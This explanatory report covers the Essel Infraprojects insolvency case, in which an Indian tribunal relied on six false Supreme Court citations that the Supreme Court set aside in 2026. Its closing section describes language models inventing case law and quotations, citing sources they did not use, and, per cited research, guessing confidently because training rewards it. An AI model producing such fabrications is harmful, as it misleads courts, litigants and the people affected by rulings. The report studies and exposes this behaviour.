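# AI-fabricated precedents in the Essel Infraprojects insolvency case: how two Indian tribunals came to rely on them and why the Supreme Court set the rulings aside

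## What was the insolvency case about, and which bodies decided it?

On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India set aside two rulings that had put a Mumbai company, Essel Infraprojects Limited, into insolvency proceedings. The first, a tribunal's order from August 2024, relied on six earlier court decisions, and for each one the case, the reference or the quoted passage was false. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court treated the false material as AI-generated and sent the dispute back for a fresh decision. On 24 August 2026 the same tribunal, with different members, put Essel into insolvency proceedings again.

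### The tribunals and the route of appeal

In India, the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) handles corporate insolvency instead of the ordinary civil courts, and it also decides company-law disputes. A lender applies to the NCLT to open insolvency proceedings against a company. A judicial member, who is a former judge or an experienced advocate, sits with a technical member from a field such as accountancy, finance or company administration. In the Essel case, the technical member wrote the NCLT's August 2024 order, *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024), on behalf of the bench.

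The losing side can appeal to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT), which may consider the facts as well as the law. Two judges and a technical member heard the Essel appeal in New Delhi, according to the legal news service LiveLaw's *Corporate Debtor's Liability As Guarantor Remains Unaffected By Internal Adjustments* (2025). Section 62 of the governing statute, the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, 2016, published on the government's India Code website, allows a further appeal to the Supreme Court only on a question of law. The appellant has 45 days to file, and the court can allow 15 more for good cause. Pooja Ramesh Singh, an Essel director whose powers the insolvency order had suspended, brought both appeals.

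### What a lender must show, and what follows

Banks and other financial creditors apply under section 7 of the Code. The applicant has to show a financial debt, which in the simplest case is money lent at interest, and a default, which means the debt is due and unpaid. Liability under a guarantee for such a loan is itself a financial debt, so a bank can proceed against a guarantor much as it would against the borrower. The guarantor then becomes the "corporate debtor" in the case.

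The default must also be at least Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees); until March 2020 the threshold was Rs 1 lakh (100,000 rupees). The lender attaches evidence of the default and names an insolvency professional to take charge of the company. If the papers are complete and that person faces no disciplinary proceedings, the tribunal has little else to decide. Since 26 May 2026 the Code has expressly barred the NCLT from rejecting such an application on any other ground. *The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code (Amendment) Act, 2026*, an article on the legal news site Bar and Bench, explains that the amendment removed some discretion that earlier case law had allowed the tribunal. The change came into force between the two NCLT orders against Essel, though the tribunal did not mention it in the second.

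The corporate insolvency resolution process (CIRP) begins when the tribunal admits the application. The board immediately loses its powers, and the insolvency professional runs the business. A moratorium halts lawsuits against the company, stops secured lenders from seizing its assets and prevents the company from disposing of them. Creditors lodge their claims, and the financial creditors form a committee to consider rescue plans. The basic period is 180 days, with an outer limit of 330 days including time spent in litigation. If no plan succeeds, the company can be liquidated. The owners and directors of a solvent guarantor therefore have a great deal to lose at the admission stage, even though the tribunal has only a few questions to decide at that point.

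The moratorium protects the company in insolvency but not those who guaranteed its debts, so a bank can still pursue the guarantor after the borrower has collapsed.

### How Indian citations and precedents work

Indian lawyers cite a decision by the parties' names and where it was published. One example is *Lata Construction v. Rameshchandra Ramniklal Shah*, (2000) 1 SCC 586, a real decision that Essel relied on in 2026. SCC stands for Supreme Court Cases, a commercial series of law reports, and the numbers are the year (2000), the volume (1) and the report's first page (586). A reference such as "2020 SCC OnLine SC 341" is to an online database, in this case entry 341 among the Supreme Court decisions of 2020. The Supreme Court also gives its judgments its own numbers, and the Essel ruling is 2026 INSC 668.

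A decision can thus have several references, each of which should lead only to that decision. Anyone with access to the reports can check whether a cited decision exists, whether its name is correct, and whether it contains the quoted words, which may be missing even when the decision is real and correctly named.

A tribunal would want Supreme Court precedents to cite because Article 141 of the Constitution makes the law that the Supreme Court declares binding on all courts in India, and tribunals are under the same obligation. Only the legal reasoning on which the earlier result depended is binding, not every passing remark in the judgment. If the Supreme Court has held that a guarantee survives a certain kind of corporate restructuring, the NCLT must apply that holding whether or not its members agree. The losing party can then argue only that its facts are different. The 2024 bench attributed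 all six of its citations to the Supreme Court.

### The loan, the guarantee and the Gorai land

On 17 December 2013, Jammu and Kashmir Bank sanctioned a credit line of Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees) to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company Limited, a company in the same group as Essel Infraprojects. The bank paid out Rs 125 crore on 28 December and the remaining Rs 75 crore two days later. These loan details come from the National Company Law Tribunal's order of August 2026, *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), which has the clearest account of the transaction. *NCLAT OKs order to admit Jammu & Kashmir Bk IBC plea* (Tripathi, 2025) names the media businessman Subhash Chandra as Essel's promoter, the Indian term for a company's founder or controlling backer.

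On 27 December 2013 Essel mortgaged 196.16 acres of land at Gorai, in the Borivali area of Mumbai, to the bank. In a separate deed the same day, it gave the bank a corporate guarantee, promising to repay the Rs 200 crore with interest, on demand, if Pan India Utilities did not. The guarantee made Essel liable with all its assets, not only the mortgaged land.

Three terms of the guarantee became important later. Under clause 9, it was additional to any other security the bank held. Under clause 11, it continued until the borrower had cleared the loan. Under clause 8, it would not end through "any absorption or by any amalgamation" of Essel with another company. Clause 8 does not mention what happened next, a demerger, in which a company transfers part of its business and carries on with the rest.

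On 4 April 2014 the Bombay High Court approved a scheme to transfer the Gorai project from Essel to its wholly owned subsidiary, Essel Urban Infrastructures. On 20 June 2014 the same court approved the subsidiary's merger into Pan India Infraprojects, another group company with a similar name to the borrower. Within six months of the mortgage, the guarantor no longer held the land, which the bank valued at roughly Rs 796 crore, about four times the original loan.

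The bank renewed the credit line on 18 November 2017 at a reduced limit of Rs 130 crore. In the renewal letter, it asked Pan India Infraprojects, as the new owner of the land, to execute the mortgage again and provide its own guarantee. The bank left all other terms unchanged and did not mention Essel's guarantee. It maintains that Pan India Infraprojects never provided the new guarantee and only signed a declaration, on 3 December 2018, acknowledging the transfer of the land.

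On 12 December 2017, less than a month after the renewal, Pan India Utilities wrote to the bank asking it to release Essel's guarantee, according to the bank's argument in the extracts of the appellate ruling on TaxTMI (2025). This request counts against Essel, since a guarantee that had ended in 2014, or in November 2017, would have needed no release.

### The default and the claim

The credit line fell due on 28 December 2018, and Pan India Utilities did not pay it off. In March 2019 the company admitted the debt and asked for more time. The National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) opened insolvency proceedings against it on 20 September 2019, in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v/s Pan India Utilities Distribution Company Limited* (2019), and ordered its liquidation in August 2020. On 29 October 2019, between those two orders, the bank called on Essel as guarantor to pay within fifteen days,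 but Essel did not reply.

The bank claimed Rs 87.43 crore from Essel, which is 874.3 million rupees, or a little over 10 million US dollars at the exchange rate of August 2024. The sum had three parts:

| Part of the claim | Indian notation (Rs) | Millions of rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, as of 1 March 2019 | 69,96,71,800.37 | 699.67 |
| Interest, to 30 June 2020 | 17,36,47,021.00 | 173.65 |
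| Legal and other charges | 9,99,104.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 87,43,17,925.37 | 874.32 |

In its 2024 order, the NCLT put the principal at Rs 69,97,71,800, one lakh higher than the figure in the table. Only the table's figure fits the total, and it also matches the bank statement from the borrower's own insolvency case.

State Bank of India, which also held a guarantee from Essel, had filed a separate insolvency application. The NCLT admitted that application on 1 March 2023 and dismissed Jammu and Kashmir Bank's as no longer serving any purpose. The NCLAT set aside the State Bank admission on 28 April 2023, according to the insolvency regulator IBBI's list of orders, *Essel Infraprojects Limited*. The NCLT revived Jammu and Kashmir Bank's application that November.

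### Did Essel remain bound by its guarantee?

The legal question was whether Essel was still bound by its guarantee after the 2014 restructuring and the 2017 renewal. Nobody disputed that the bank had lent the money, that Pan India Utilities had defaulted, or that Essel had signed the guarantee.

The case depended largely on whether the demerger had transferred the guarantee. The bank argued that Essel had transferred only the Gorai land development project and its liabilities. It said the guarantee stayed with Essel because it supported another company's borrowing and was unrelated to the project. Essel argued that the guarantee was covered by a passage in the High Court's order transferring the "assets/ liabilities of the Demerged Company", and that a court-approved scheme overrode clause 8. The surrounding text favours the bank's account of what was transferred, because it refers to assets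 and liabilities of the "Demerged Undertaking", meaning the project alone.

Essel also argued that it would be commercially unreasonable for a company to give up the land securing a loan and still have to repay that loan. The bank argued that Essel had fewer assets to pay from once the land was gone, which was why the bank had sought a second guarantor alongside Essel. Both sides told the tribunal in 2024 that the mortgage and the guarantee were independent of each other, but they disagreed about whether the guarantee had transferred with the land.

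The NCLT dealt with six defences in its 2024 order, and it attached one of the six false citations to its rejection of each:

- The renewal letter of 2017 did not mention Essel's guarantee, so the bank had given it up.
- The bank had asked Pan India Infraprojects for a guarantee, which took the place of Essel's.
- The demerger and merger had transferred Essel's liability to other companies.
- The bank's application did not state the date of default.
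- The bank was already pursuing the borrower and Pan India Infraprojects and could not pursue Essel as well.
- The bank officer who filed the application lacked the authority to start insolvency proceedings.

Essel also complained about the demand notice, and the tribunal dismissed that complaint without citing any case.

The defence about parallel proceedings concerned Pan India Infraprojects, which had itself entered insolvency. Essel gave two dates for this, 15 April 2019 and 16 July 2020. The later one is probably right, since it matches a separate order in that company's case on the IBBI website. The company went into liquidation in October 2023, and the bank claimed there as a secured creditor based on the Gorai mortgage. *NCLT Allows J&K Bank’s Appeal, Recognises It As Secured Creditor* (Lotlikar, 2026) reported in March 2026 that another NCLT bench had accepted the bank's secured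 status. Essel accused the bank of inconsistency, saying the bank had argued in that liquidation that Pan India Infraprojects had taken Essel's place under both the mortgage and the guarantee.

Essel lost before the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) in 2024 and again before the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) in 2025. Eleven days after the second loss, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd & Anr* (2025), the Supreme Court agreed to hear from the bank and ordered both sides to leave matters as they stood. The interim order was two sentences long and did not mention the fabricated citations.

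### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2013 | Jammu and Kashmir Bank sanctions Rs 200 crore for Pan India Utilities |
| 27 December 2013 | Essel Infraprojects signs the guarantee and mortgages the Gorai land |
| 4 April 2014 | Bombay High Court approves the demerger of the Gorai project to Essel Urban |
| 20 June 2014 | Bombay High Court approves the merger of Essel Urban into Pan India Infraprojects |
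| 18 November 2017 | Bank renews the credit line at Rs 130 crore |
| 28 December 2018 | Credit line falls due and Pan India Utilities defaults |
| 20 September 2019 | NCLT opens insolvency proceedings against Pan India Utilities |
| 29 October 2019 | Bank demands payment from Essel |
| 1 March 2023 | NCLT admits State Bank of India's application against Essel and dismisses Jammu and Kashmir Bank's |
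| 28 April 2023 | NCLAT sets aside the State Bank admission |
| 2 November 2023 | NCLT revives Jammu and Kashmir Bank's application |
| 28 August 2024 | NCLT admits that application, relying on the six false citations |
| 11 September 2025 | NCLAT dismisses Singh's appeal |
| 22 September 2025 | Supreme Court orders the parties to maintain the status quo |
| 2 July 2026 | Supreme Court sets aside both rulings and asks the NCLT to decide afresh, preferably within two weeks |
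| 24 August 2026 | NCLT admits the application again |

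## What did the tribunal cite, and what was wrong with each citation?

The National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) gave its reasons for admitting the bank's application in the last nineteen numbered paragraphs of its order of 28 August 2024. Writing for the bench in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited*, technical member Madhu Sinha (2024) took Essel's defences one at a time. For six of them, Sinha stated the defence, named a Supreme Court decision with its law-report reference, and then gave a passage in quotation marks that disposed of the point. Each passage looks like an extract from the judgment named above it, but none of them comes from that judgment.

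Counsel for Pooja Ramesh Singh, the suspended Essel director who had brought the appeal, objected to the six citations. The Supreme Court of India then looked up all six itself in 2026 and listed the results in its judgment. Neither side disputed that the material was false.

| NCLT paragraph | Decision the tribunal cited | Defence the tribunal rejected | Proposition the tribunal attributed to the Supreme Court | What the Supreme Court found in 2026 |
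|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The 2017 renewal letter did not mention Essel's guarantee, so the bank had given it up | A corporate guarantee is an independent contract and binds the guarantor as long as the debt is valid | The reference belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*; the passage does not exist |
| 45 | Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | The bank's request for a guarantee from Pan India Infraprojects replaced Essel's | A request for additional security does not invalidate the original guarantee | Correct citation; the passage does not exist |
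| 47 | ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd., (2019) 16 SCC 528 | The demerger and merger moved Essel's liability to other companies | A general corporate guarantee survives a restructuring unless its terms limit it or the law alters it | Citation does not exist |
| 49 | V.S. Dempo & Co. Ltd. v. Reliance Communications Ltd., (2021) 10 SCC 176 | The application did not state the date of default | A missing date does not defeat an application that otherwise proves debt and default | Citation does not exist |
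| 51 | Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty & Anr., (2018) 16 SCC 228 | The bank was already pursuing the borrower and Pan India Infraprojects | A secured creditor keeps its rights over mortgaged property after a merger or restructuring transfers that property | Correct citation; the passage does not exist |
| 53 | Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | The officer who filed the application lacked authority | A broad power of attorney covers proceedings under the insolvency code | Citation does not exist |

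### Why "six fake judgments" is inaccurate

Three of the six decisions do not exist: *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure*, *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* and *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank*. The Supreme Court listed each as "Non-existent citation", without explaining whether the cited page numbers fall in the middle of another case or beyond the end of the volume. Some of the named parties are real, including ICICI Bank and Reliance Communications, which makes the titles plausible.

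*Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* are real decisions, and the tribunal gave the right reference for both. Only the passages are invented.

In the State Bank citation, the tribunal attached the wrong case name and an invented passage to a genuine reference. The Court described this as a "Wrong citation of an existing reported judgment", which could suggest that the State Bank case exists and the tribunal only got its number wrong. But a footnote gives the correct case name as *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*.

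Three of the six judgments are invented and three exist, but the quoted text is false in all six. Most accounts blur this distinction. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT judgment for relying on hallucinated AI-generated citations*, published on the day of the ruling, described the tribunal's authorities collectively as non-existent, fake and hallucinated. The Supreme Court also began the paragraph by calling the judgments "non-existent", then listed three that exist. A chartered accountant's commentary, TaxGuru's *SC Sets Aside Orders Based on AI-Generated Fake Citations*, separates the categories and reaches the same count of three, two and one.

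Looking up the references exposes the three invented decisions but not the other three faulty citations. The State Bank reference leads to a decision, but the parties' names are different, so the reader has to compare those too. For *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*, the reference and names both match, and only someone who opens the judgments and looks for the quoted words will find the problem.

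The suspended director's counsel, Madhavi Divan, seems to have reached that second stage before the Supreme Court's own examination. At an earlier hearing, Divan told the judges that only two of the decisions could be verified, according to Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*. The article does not name the two, but the number fits *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*. By the final hearing, Divan was also arguing that even where a citation was accurate, the quoted paragraph could not be found in the judgment.

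### What the invented decisions were used for

The most important of the three was *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure*, because the tribunal used it against Essel's main defence, that the court-approved restructuring of 2014 had moved the guarantee to another company. Sinha called the decision "instrumental". According to the passage that follows that remark, a "general corporate guarantee" remains enforceable after a restructuring, and a transfer of assets and liabilities does not necessarily affect it, unless the guarantee itself limits its scope. This settles almost exactly the question in dispute in the bank's favour, so a real Supreme Court ruling in those terms would have left Essel very little to argue.

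The bench also based this finding on the guarantee deed, which it quoted in the preceding paragraph of its ruling, concluding that the guarantee was a separate agreement, not tied to the Gorai project. But it cited the invented decision in support of that conclusion, so the reader cannot tell how much the finding depended on either one.

The tribunal cited *V.S. Dempo*, a false authority, in answer to Essel's procedural objection that the bank's application gave no date of default. According to the quoted passage, the date is relevant but its absence can be forgiven. The tribunal then supplied a date itself, 29 October 2019, holding that default on a corporate guarantee occurs when the lender calls on the guarantor to pay. It described this rule as well-settled law but cited no case for it.

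The tribunal used *Sarbjit Singh* to answer a precedent that Essel had put forward. The bank's officer, Fayaz Ahmad Wani, had filed the application under a general power of attorney from 2015. Essel argued that such a document had to authorise insolvency proceedings specifically, and relied on a decision by the appellate tribunal, the NCLAT, about a company called Palogix Infrastructure. The bench's findings do not mention Palogix. The bench reasoned that the officer's broad powers were "likely to include" filing an insolvency case, and cited *Sarbjit Singh* as a Supreme Court ruling that confirmed this. Supreme Court rulings outrank those of the NCLAT, so a reader who believed the citation would have had no reason to ask why the bench had not addressed the Palogix decision.

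### Following one reference to its source

The State Bank citation is the clearest example of how much a false authority can differ from the real decision. Essel had based an argument on the 2017 renewal letter. The tribunal replied that the letter kept all existing terms in force, then cited the Supreme Court for the rule that a guarantor remains bound while the debt is valid.

The citation 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 belongs to *M. Subramaniam and Another versus S. Janaki and Another* (2020), a criminal appeal in which neither State Bank of India nor Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure was a party. The Supreme Court of India decided it on 20 March 2020 in an eight-page order by Justices N.V. Ramana, Mohan M. Shantanagoudar and Sanjiv Khanna. The judges marked the order "Non-Reportable", the label for rulings that they do not consider to be of wider legal interest, though it also appears in the printed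 reports at (2020) 16 SCC 728.

The dispute arose at an engineering college in Trichy, Tamil Nadu, that an educational trust had set up. S. Janaki, whom the other side described as a trustee, filed a criminal complaint in September 2008 and later asked the Madras High Court to make the police act on it. In January 2010 the High Court ordered the police to register a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India, and to investigate. The college's chairman and vice-chairman, who had not been parties to the High Court case, appealed. They argued that Janaki was using criminal law to pursue a civil dispute.

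The Supreme Court stayed the High Court's order in March 2010, but the police still registered the case the following month, which the judges noted with surprise and concern. On the main question, they agreed with the appellants. Under *Sakiri Vasu v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, an earlier decision of the Court, someone whose complaint the police ignore should first go to the superintendent of police and then to a magistrate, who can order and supervise an investigation. The judges also quoted a later ruling's concern that High Courts would be flooded with such petitions if they entertained them. They therefore cancelled the High Court's direction, but left Janaki free to approach the magistrate and the police free to register a case if they found that someone had committed an offence.

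The words "guarantee", "bank" and "loan" do not appear anywhere in the order, so nobody could have arrived at the tribunal's proposition by misreading it or stretching it too far, the usual ways lawyers get a precedent wrong. A typing error does not explain the citation either. If someone had mistyped the number of a genuine State Bank decision, that decision should still contain the passage, but the Supreme Court recorded the passage itself as non-existent.

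### The incense-stick trademark and the gas-cylinder company

*Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* comes closer to the subject, since it involves a bank, a borrower in default and a guarantor. The tribunal cited it for the principle that a secured creditor keeps its rights over mortgaged property after a merger or restructuring transfers the property to a new owner, and called this principle "directly applicable".

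The real case was about a trademark for incense sticks. The borrower had taken a credit facility in about 2001, with his son as guarantor, and defaulted on roughly Rs 53.5 lakh (5.35 million rupees), according to the extract on TaxTMI. After the bank sued in the debt recovery tribunal in Bangalore, the borrower tried to settle the debt in October 2003 by signing over the trademark, "EENADU". A court later gave a judgment that relied on this deed. The Supreme Court had to decide whether that judgment prevented the bank from disputing the deed's validity.

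*Canara Bank versus N.G. Subbaraya Setty & Anr* (Nariman, 2018) begins with the Roman origins of *res judicata*, the rule that parties may not reopen a matter that a court has finally decided between them. An exception to the rule applied here because statutes prohibited what the deed was meant to do. Under the Trade Marks Act, a court could not accept an unregistered deed as proof that the trademark had been transferred unless it specifically directed otherwise. Under the Banking Regulation Act, a bank could not go into the business of selling incense sticks, according to the extract published by Tax Management India. The Supreme Court allowed the bank's appeal and dismissed the borrower's suit, according to TaxTMI's *2018 (4) TMI 1901*.

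Canara Bank won on the ground that it could not lawfully have taken the asset. The headnote, a summary printed above a reported judgment, also states that trademarks were not part of the security for the loan (National Digital Library of India, listed under Supreme Court of India, 2018). The tribunal in Mumbai therefore used a decision about the limits on what a bank may accept from a borrower as authority for how far a bank's rights over its security extend.

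Even if the passage had been genuine, it would not have answered Essel's objection that the bank was already proceeding against the borrower and against Pan India Infraprojects, which now held the Gorai land. A rule that a mortgage follows the land would help the bank against Pan India Infraprojects, but it has no bearing on whether the bank could also proceed against Essel, which no longer owned the land and was being pursued on its guarantee. A member of the bench or a lawyer for Essel could have noticed this without doubting that the quotation was real.

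The Supreme Court recorded that the citation for *Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India* was correct but the cited paragraph did not exist. It did not describe what the case had decided. The first party is presumably Everest Kanto Cylinder, a Mumbai manufacturer of steel gas cylinders established in 1978, although both the tribunal and the Supreme Court spell the name "Kento". The Union of India is the name under which the central government sues and is sued. A manufacturer's dispute with the government is an unlikely source for a rule about lenders who ask for a second guarantor, but the title alone does not rule this out, because companies also give guarantees to public authorities.

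### What a reader could notice without a database

The plainest warning in the passages is that most of them are not written in a judge's voice. Supreme Court judges call themselves "we" and their institution "this Court", but five of the six supposed extracts in the tribunal's order describe the Court from outside, as someone writing about a judgment would. One begins "The Court emphasized that", another "The Supreme Court held that", and the passage under the State Bank citation reports that the Court "upheld the enforceability of corporate guarantees". The exception is the *Sarbjit Singh* passage, which consists of two general statements about powers of attorney.

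The grammar around the quotations shows the same thing. In paragraph 47, Sinha introduced the quotation attributed to the ICICI decision with "holds that", but the quotation itself begins "The Court emphasized that". As written, the sentence says that the Supreme Court held that the Supreme Court had emphasised something.

The *M. Subramaniam* order shows what a genuine quotation looks like. It reproduces eight consecutive paragraphs from *Sakiri Vasu*, numbered 11 to 18, with a footnote giving the law-report reference. The quoted text is in the first person ("we would like to state"), names sections of the criminal procedure code, and quotes earlier cases. None of the tribunal's six passages has a paragraph number, a section number, a date, a party's name or any fact from the case it supposedly came from. Without paragraph numbers, a lawyer would not have known where in the judgment to look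 for the surrounding text.

A hurried drafter might innocently copy a third-person headnote from a law report, or a summary from a digest or news site, and put it in quotation marks as the Court's own words. The style of the passages therefore could not prove that they were invented, but it did show that they were not extracts from judgments, which was reason enough to look for the originals. Genuine headnotes also tend to be specific. The one for *Canara Bank* lists the sections of the Banking Regulation Act that the deed had breached.

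In paragraph 46 of its order, the tribunal reproduced parts of Essel's guarantee and gave the pages of the bank's petition on which they appear. Someone evidently copied this text from the document, because it is full of old-fashioned drafting and what look like scanning errors, such as "10" for "to" and "ay" for "any". The passages attributed to the Supreme Court have none of this roughness, with one exception. The *Everest Kento* passage has a second opening quotation mark in the middle of a sentence, before the word "invalidate". That sentence also does not quite make sense, because the guarantee is both the subject and the object of "invalidate". A drafter may have joined two pieces of text there or simply mistyped.

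That passage also fits badly with the one before it. In paragraph 44 the Supreme Court supposedly calls a corporate guarantee "an independent contract", while in paragraph 45 it supposedly holds that one "is dependent on the underlying transaction". The bench presented both as rulings of the same court without trying to reconcile them. A lawyer can do so, since a guarantee is a separate agreement but is of little use without a debt to guarantee.

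Other oddities are weaker evidence. Two of the case names contain the words "Urban Infrastructure", and Essel had a subsidiary called Essel Urban Infrastructures. Whoever or whatever produced the citations may have taken the words from the case papers, but they are ordinary words in the name of an Indian property company. The State Bank passage uses the American spelling "honored", where an Indian judge would normally write "honoured". But American spellings such as "favor" and "defense" also appear in the tribunal's summary of the facts and Essel's submissions, so the spelling does not distinguish the false passages from the rest of the order.

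How closely the citations fit Essel's objections should perhaps have attracted more attention than any of this. Essel raised objections ranging from the effect of a demerger to the wording of a power of attorney, and for six of them the tribunal cited a Supreme Court ruling in the bank's favour, mostly phrased in the terms of the objection itself. Lawyers sometimes find a case that matches their problem, but a real precedent usually arises from different facts, and the court has to explain why its reasoning still applies. The bench gave no such explanation for any of the six, and could hardly have given one, because the passages contained no facts to compare with Essel's.

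## How does AI invent legal citations, and is that what happened here?

The passages in the tribunal's order answered Essel's objections closely but did not come from any judgment. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, easily produces text like this when someone asks it for case law, because it writes by repeatedly adding likely words to the text so far. At each step, it uses patterns from a very large body of training text to calculate how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next, then adds one of the likelier ones.

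### How a model writes a citation

If a user asks for an Indian Supreme Court decision holding that a corporate guarantee survives a demerger, a model may well start the case name with "ICICI Bank Ltd. v.", because banks often sue on guarantees, and follow it with a property or infrastructure company. It then adds a reference. Indian judgments and legal articles are full of references like "(2019) 16 SCC 528", always in the same format, so a model that has processed even a modest number of them will get the form right almost every time.

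The digits are harder to get right, because a real case has only one correct combination and a model can reproduce it only if the case appeared often enough in its training data. For an obscure or nonexistent case, many digits are about equally likely, and the model picks some anyway. This process doesn't include checking which case is actually in volume 16 at page 528, so a wrong citation looks just like a right one.

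A model produces the quoted passage in the same way. Headnotes, digests and law-firm newsletters describe judgments in sentences that begin "The Court held that". A model can write in that style whether or not its training text included the case.

This may also explain why the tribunal's references failed in different ways. SCC OnLine entries are numbered in sequence, so almost any low number after "2020 SCC OnLine SC" belongs to a real decision. In the printed reports, a decision begins on one page and can run for dozens more, so a made-up page number will usually fall in the middle of another case. Invented digits would therefore tend to produce the errors the Supreme Court found, with one online reference leading to an unrelated criminal appeal and three printed references leading to no such case.

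The references for *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* were correct. A model could have reproduced them from its training, or a person could have typed them in and asked what the cases had decided. Models of that period were bad at answering such questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 answers from a 2024 dataset by Dahl and colleagues, in which language models had stated the main holding of a US case from its reference and year. Only 42 were correct, even though the sample favoured answers that had passed an earlier consistency test.

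### Why the invented authority fits the argument

Lawyers usually read cases before deciding what they support, but someone who asks a chatbot for authority for a conclusion starts with the conclusion. A likely response is a case that states it in nearly the same words. In paragraph 45 of the 2024 order, Sinha wrote that "seeking additional guarantee does not invalidate the original Corporate Guarantee". The passage just above, attributed to the Supreme Court, contains the words "invalidate the original guarantee when additional security is sought".

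The way developers train and test models may make this worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises Kalai and colleagues' explanation that standard training and tests reward confident guessing over admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses therefore tends to score higher than one that sometimes declines to answer.

Naboulsi then measured the effect of asking for citations. Twelve versions of openly downloadable models answered 900 questions, a third of them about US federal case law, under four prompts. Nine of the versions had been further trained to turn them from raw text predictors into assistants. Under a neutral prompt, an estimated 34% of these assistants' answers contained at least one citation that was fabricated or did not support the claim. The rate rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. A prompt that asked for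 a long answer but did not mention sources gave a rate 28 points lower than that, so length alone does not explain the increase.

The figure for the three raw versions fell instead, from 9% to under 1%, but they seldom cited anything. Raw models and assistants also differed in this way on the case-law questions alone. When the models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all twelve versions. Naboulsi did not test the leading commercial models, which are much larger, so the direction of the effect is more informative here than the exact rates.

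Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a test closer to legal research. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, and the model had to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these", which was also on the list. Six text-generating models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did worst. Demir used mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better.

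### What a legal database changes

Many legal research products add retrieval, which means the software searches a database of judgments and statutes and puts the documents it finds in the model's prompt before the model answers. The model can then copy the case name and reference from a real document, which the user can open to check. This ought to make wholly invented cases much rarer.

The search may still miss the relevant case or return one that only looks relevant, and the model may misstate what the case decided. The model may also write a claim from its training and cite a retrieved document for it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test of this last error, in which researchers altered the retrieved passages so that none contained the answer the model gave from training. The four models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), still cited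 a passage that said something different for between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from training. The models were small, and the test found only 35 to 70 such claims in each, but a citation was clearly no sign that the model had used the source.

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of a real source that does not support the answer. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. An AI could answer yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking only that the rule exists and concerns appeals would not reveal the error.

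Demir cites two older measurements that suggest how much retrieval helps. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues reported that general-purpose models gave false or unsupported answers to legal questions at least 58% of the time. Magesh and colleagues later found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools with retrieval, including some that sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The two studies used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to the benefit. Both figures include wrong statements about the law as well as invented cases, and the models tested are now well out of date.

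Courts have also seen many real cases cited for the wrong point. Demir reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

One way to prevent invented citations is to stop the software from suggesting cases. A footnote in the Supreme Court's judgment, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), quotes the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales on its approval of an AI-driven law firm, Garfield Law. The firm's system cannot propose case law, which the regulator called "a high-risk area" for language models.

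If a model produced the tribunal's citations, it probably had no legal database or didn't use one properly, because a working search is very unlikely to have returned three decisions that do not exist. The false passage attributed to *Canara Bank* is weaker evidence of this, because a model can misdescribe a real case whether or not it has looked the case up.

### How often models invent citations

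Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models still invent citations. They took court filings that contained AI-generated citations, worked out 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models. Each model had been the default for free users at some time between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

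The rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Liu and colleagues did not count invented quotations from real cases as hallucinations, so four of the tribunal's six citations would meet their definition, but *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* would not.

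The mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o are the closest in date to the tribunal's August 2024 order. If each citation independently had a 1.23% chance of being false, at least four out of six would be false about once in three million attempts. That figure should not be taken literally, because errors in a single document are not independent and this case attracted attention only because the citations were false. But it suggests that a rate for American law is a poor guide to Indian law, or that someone used a weaker model.

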